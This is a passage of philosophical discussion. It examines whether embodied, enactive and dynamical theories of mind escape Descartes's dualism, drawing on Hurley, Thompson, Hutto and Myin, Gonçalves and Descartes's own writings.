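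Hurley (2001), in *Perception and action*, finds two separate assumptions in the traditional view. The first is that causation runs mainly from perception to action, and the second is that perceiving and acting are only means to each other. Noë (2006), in *Precis of Action in Perception*, illustrates the second with a photographer who carries a camera to a good vantage point. Carrying the camera makes the photograph possible but is not part of it. Ecological psychologists reject the first assumption but keep the second, behaviourists do the reverse, and Hurley rejects both.

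Feedback between movement and sensation is enough to refute the one-way flow but, as *Hurley's Transcendental Enactivism* points out, it doesn't show that perceiving and acting depend on each other by their very nature. Hurley's argument for this stronger claim begins with an idea from Kant. When you see a red pencil, your experience of the colour and your experience of the pencil belong to one point of view. A third mental state representing that they belong together wouldn't explain this, because it too would need to be unified with them. Hurley looks for the source of the unity in the perceiver's agency. She wants her account to cover animals too, so she doesn't follow Kant in requiring the perceiver to apply concepts.

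Even if Hurley is right, rejecting the sandwich doesn't show that the mind extends beyond the head. Hohwy also rejects it, since he thinks perceiving and acting are two ways of reducing the same prediction errors, yet he places even the muscles outside the mind's boundary. And if directing one's attention can be enough to make one an agent, a brain might be an agent by itself.

### The charge against the rivals

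Descartes held that two things are really distinct if each can exist without the other, and he thought this was true of mind and body. This is a useful test for the charges that follow, because many of them object to a theory merely for distinguishing two things. Distinguishing them does not imply that each could exist without the other. A whirlpool, for example, differs from the still water around it but could not exist without water.

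Theories of grounded concepts are the easiest to accuse of keeping the Cartesian picture. Morris (2010), in *Empirical and Phenomenological Studies of Embodied Cognition*, complains that Damasio sets out to show how much the body matters but ends up counting it only as the brain represents it. Morris thinks this turns the old dualism of mind and body into one of brain and body. Barsalou's simulations are open to the same objection, but he can accept it without much damage to his theory, which is about the form in which the brain stores concepts. He never claimed that they were stored anywhere else.

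Morris also accuses brain-bound theorists of keeping Descartes's idea of the body as a dumb machine. He cites cockroaches that react to a blast of air too quickly for nerves to be responsible; the springiness of their legs and muscles produces the reaction. This is good evidence that bodies help to control movement, but odd evidence against Descartes, who would have welcomed a leg that steadied itself mechanically. According to Masís, Wheeler stresses that Descartes explained many abilities that we would call psychological by the workings of the bodily machine alone.

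Dynamical models start by dividing an agent from its environment and then describe how each affects the other. The philosopher John Haugeland, in *Mind embodied and embedded*, argues that accounts based on interaction still preserve a Cartesian separation, because interaction requires two things. He prefers to speak of the "intimacy" of mind, body and world, meaning a mingling so thorough that it undermines the distinction between them. A dynamicist like Beer can answer that the division is a tool for analysis. As with the two pendulums, one can often divide a coupled system in several ways and get the same predictions. Descartes's test favours the dynamicist, because although Beer's simulated agent is distinct from the falling circle, its skill at catching circles doesn't exist without circles to catch.

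Autopoietic enactivists seem to have more trouble escaping the Cartesian picture, because their theory begins with a cell that makes its own boundary, which sounds like a mind with an inside and an outside. Zahidi replies on their behalf that organism and environment constantly shape each other, so there is no absolute border between them. A simpler reply is that there is a border but it doesn't cut the organism off from the world, since a bacterium can't live without what passes through it. Hohwy's boundary, by contrast, separates a mind from everything it can only infer. The enactivists' border still limits what they can claim. If the organism is what makes sense of things, then sugar is something a bacterium deals with and not a part of it, so autopoietic enactivists can't also claim that the world is part of the mind in the way a notebook might be.

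Enactivists are suspected of idealism because they claim that organisms "bring forth" their worlds. If they mean only that sugar counts as food because of a bacterium's metabolism, the claim is no more idealist than saying that chocolate is poisonous to dogs. In *Sensorimotor subjectivity and the enactive approach to experience*, Thompson also describes the object of experience as conditioned by the subject's mental activity, but he means the object as the subject experiences it, so this claim is fairly mild too.

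He gets closer to idealism when he follows Merleau-Ponty, who held that nobody can specify what the world is apart from the subject. Geologists do specify what the Earth was like before anything lived on it, and enactivists need such an Earth to explain where the first cells came from. Enactivists can avoid the problem by keeping the modest claim about food and dropping the general one about the world. Some phenomenologists would think this concedes too much. For them, any description of the early Earth is the work of human subjects and makes sense only against the background of their experience. This is true of the description, but it doesn't follow that the Earth itself depended on anyone.

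Critics charge that radical enactivists split minds into two kinds, those with content and those without. This split resembles Descartes's division between humans and animals. He thought that animals' lack of language showed that they had no reason, and Hutto and Myin think that without language there are no thoughts that could be true or false. But Hutto and Myin credit animals with minds, whereas Descartes considered them machines. They also think that most of what an adult does in catching a ball or climbing stairs involves no content, so their division applies within each person as well as between people and animals. The division also fails Descartes's test for a real distinction, because thoughts with content can't exist without the basic abilities that language builds on.

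Zahidi considers the division an advantage. The Soviet philosophers he admires, Evald Ilyenkov and Felix Mikhailov, held that one thing represents another only through social practices. Ilyenkov's model was money, which represents the value of goods because of what people do with it. He considered it as hopeless to look for thought inside the skull as to look for that value in a coin's chemistry. But a theory that makes all thinking depend on human history seems to leave animals with no minds at all, so Zahidi borrows the idea of contentless minds from radical enactivism to account for them. This solution works only if somebody can explain how children and our ancestors got from contentless minds to minds with content, and the best argument against radical enactivism concerns that transition.

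### An enactivist functionalism

Enactivists usually present functionalism as part of what they reject. Gonçalves (2025), in *Enactivism and the Cognitivist Triad*, argues that they needn't reject it. On his reading, autopoietic enactivism is itself a radical functionalism that takes its functions from biology. Enactivists explain sense-making by what an organism's activity does to maintain the organism, which is a kind of functional role.

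Gonçalves also tries to reconcile enactivism with representation and computation. He treats content as a tool scientists use to model the brain, not as a property brain states have in themselves, so the hard problem of how brain states acquire content no longer arises. He defines computation by what a mechanism does, without reference to content, and uses the mechanism's causal structure to limit which computations scientists may ascribe to it.

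Di Paolo and Thompson's objection about precariousness also applies to this proposal, as does the reply that a functionalist can require real decay and repair. But that requirement makes functionalism much more demanding, and few computers would meet it.

Gonçalves's argument doesn't return enactivism to the Cartesian picture, since functionalism isn't one of the four theses and a causal role can extend across a body and its surroundings. His version of representation also doesn't bring back the idea that minds know the world through inner ideas, because the content belongs to the scientist's model. For the same reason, his reconciliation may not satisfy both sides. Someone who thinks a rat's place cells stand for places whether or not anyone is modelling them will say he has conceded the main point to the enactivists.

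### The body-body problem

Morris argues that the old mind-body problem was badly put, because those who posed it described mind and body independently of each other and then asked how they fit together. Thompson replaces it with what he calls the body-body problem, so for him a problem remains even if there is no separate mind.

He distinguishes the living body, the organism that biologists study, from the lived body, the body as its owner experiences it. When you pick up a cup of hot tea, your attention is on the cup, but you also feel the heat in your fingers, and you don't have to work out whose fingers they are. Both kinds of body are involved when your right hand touches your left. The left hand is at first a thing you feel, but your attention can shift so that it becomes the hand that feels the right. Merleau-Ponty used this example to argue that a person is a bodily subject, and wrote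 "I am my body". The body-body problem is the question of how the living body and the lived body are related.

Thompson thinks this is an improvement because both sides of the gap are now bodies and both involve life. A critic will say that he has only changed the names. We still want to know why a living body should feel like anything to itself, and that looks like the question we started with.

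Thompson's own discussion gives the critic some support. He follows Hurley and Noë in distinguishing two explanatory gaps. The comparative gap concerns why a given brain process goes with seeing rather than, say, hearing. The absolute gap concerns why any brain process goes with experience at all. Hurley and Noë used patterns of movement and sensation to address the comparative gap, and admitted that this left the absolute one open. O'Regan, Noë and Myin tried to close the absolute gap as well, with corporality and alerting capacity, the features they had used to explain why the front of a tomato seems present.

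Thompson replies that their account explains how an object becomes available to you, but not why the experience of it is yours. He also asks who has the practical knowledge they rely on. A homing missile also responds to changes in its input, but its knowledge is only something an observer attributes to it. Thompson wants to add a self-maintaining organism that has this knowledge, and the unreflective awareness of your own body that comes with actions such as holding a cup.

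Neither addition closes the absolute gap. Bacteria maintain themselves, so either bacteria have experiences or self-maintenance isn't enough for experience. Awareness of one's own body is already a form of experience, so it can't explain why experience exists at all. Thompson doesn't claim otherwise, and speaks of bridging the gap without reducing one side to the other.

The problem has therefore shifted, and its new form may be easier to study. Thompson describes a proposal by Dorothée Legrand that people experience their bodies as their own when acting because their intentions, movements and resulting sensations match. Experimenters can disturb each of these separately and ask people how their bodies feel. This could explain much about why the lived body feels as it does, but not why there is any feeling at all.

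### In defence of Descartes

A materialist may see nothing wrong with being Cartesian in this reduced sense. In 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia put the classic objection to Descartes, that an immaterial mind has no way to move a body. A brain is physical, so it doesn't face this objection. Saying that the brain does the thinking is no more dualist than saying that the stomach does the digesting. Adams and Aizawa also defend only what they call contingent intracranialism, the view that cognition happens to take place inside the skull. They don't say that it has to, so they aren't committed to a mind that is closed off by nature.

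*Embodiment and Human Action* makes the opposite complaint, that materialists rejected one of Descartes's two substances and kept the other. This does not damage materialism, because materialists did not keep his idea of matter as mere extension in space, which physicists gave up long ago. Opposing Descartes is also less distinctive than enactivists sometimes suggest. Danka points out in *Enactivism and the mind-body gap* that most twentieth-century philosophers of mind opposed him in one way or another, and that the most extreme materialists did so by denying that mental states exist.

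Some philosophers gladly accept the label "Cartesian". In *Much Ado about Nothing*, Balogh and Tőzsér defend a Cartesian view of bodily experience without positing an immaterial mind. They argue that because phantom pain in a missing foot can feel exactly like pain in a real one, the foot needn't exist for the pain to occur. In the same way, they say, someone could seem to have a body without having one.

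The last step needs more argument. Any banknote in your wallet might be a forgery, but it doesn't follow that all banknotes ever made could be forgeries. Similarly, perhaps a person can have a phantom foot only because the rest of the body, or its past, is real. We could not tell from the experience itself whether that is so.

Balogh and Tőzsér also offer three cases in which the body a person feels differs from the person's actual body. In a thought experiment, surgeons connect John's brain to the nerves of Frank's body, so that when somebody touches Frank's leg, John feels the leg as his own. In an out-of-body experience, a man lying in bed felt himself pull his hands out of his physical hands, as if out of gloves, and float away. After a stroke, a woman insisted that her left arm belonged to someone else. When doctors showed her that it was attached to her shoulder, she answered that her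 eyes and her feelings didn't agree and that she had to believe her feelings.

These cases show that the lived body doesn't always match the physical one, but embodied theorists don't need to claim that it does. They say that there is one body, which its owner can experience from the inside, and people can be badly wrong about things they experience. Everyone in the three cases has a living body, and John has the use of two. The man who floated out of bed reported having real limbs while he did it. The cases also show that how a body feels depends heavily on the brain, which a brain-bound theorist can welcome, but they don't show that a point of view could exist without a body.

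Descartes himself believed that it could, but he didn't think of the body as a vehicle. In the sixth of his *Meditations* he wrote that pain, hunger and thirst teach him that he is not in his body "like a pilot in his ship". A pilot finds damage to his ship by looking, and if we were like pilots, we would notice our injuries the same way and feel no pain. Descartes concluded that he and his body were so closely joined and mixed together that they formed a single whole. This closely resembles Haugeland's "intimacy". Thompson quotes the passage too, and replies that for Descartes self and body are still two things, however tightly joined. That is fair, since Descartes argues for their real distinction in the same *Meditation*.

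Still, the Descartes whom embodied theorists oppose is partly a simplification. In *Descartes a testi emlékezetről*, a study of Descartes on bodily memory, Schmal (2014) finds many ideas that people now call non-Cartesian, and is tempted to include even the extended mind among them. In a letter of 1640, for instance, Descartes wrote that a lute player has part of his memory in his hands, because practice has made it easy for the fingers to take up certain positions. Welchman doubts that such details matter to the case against cognitive science, since a caricature of Descartes could have misled scientists just as well as the real one. But they do matter for understanding how closely a dualist can tie thought to the body, since Descartes placed part of the player's memory in his hands and still held that the mind could survive without them.
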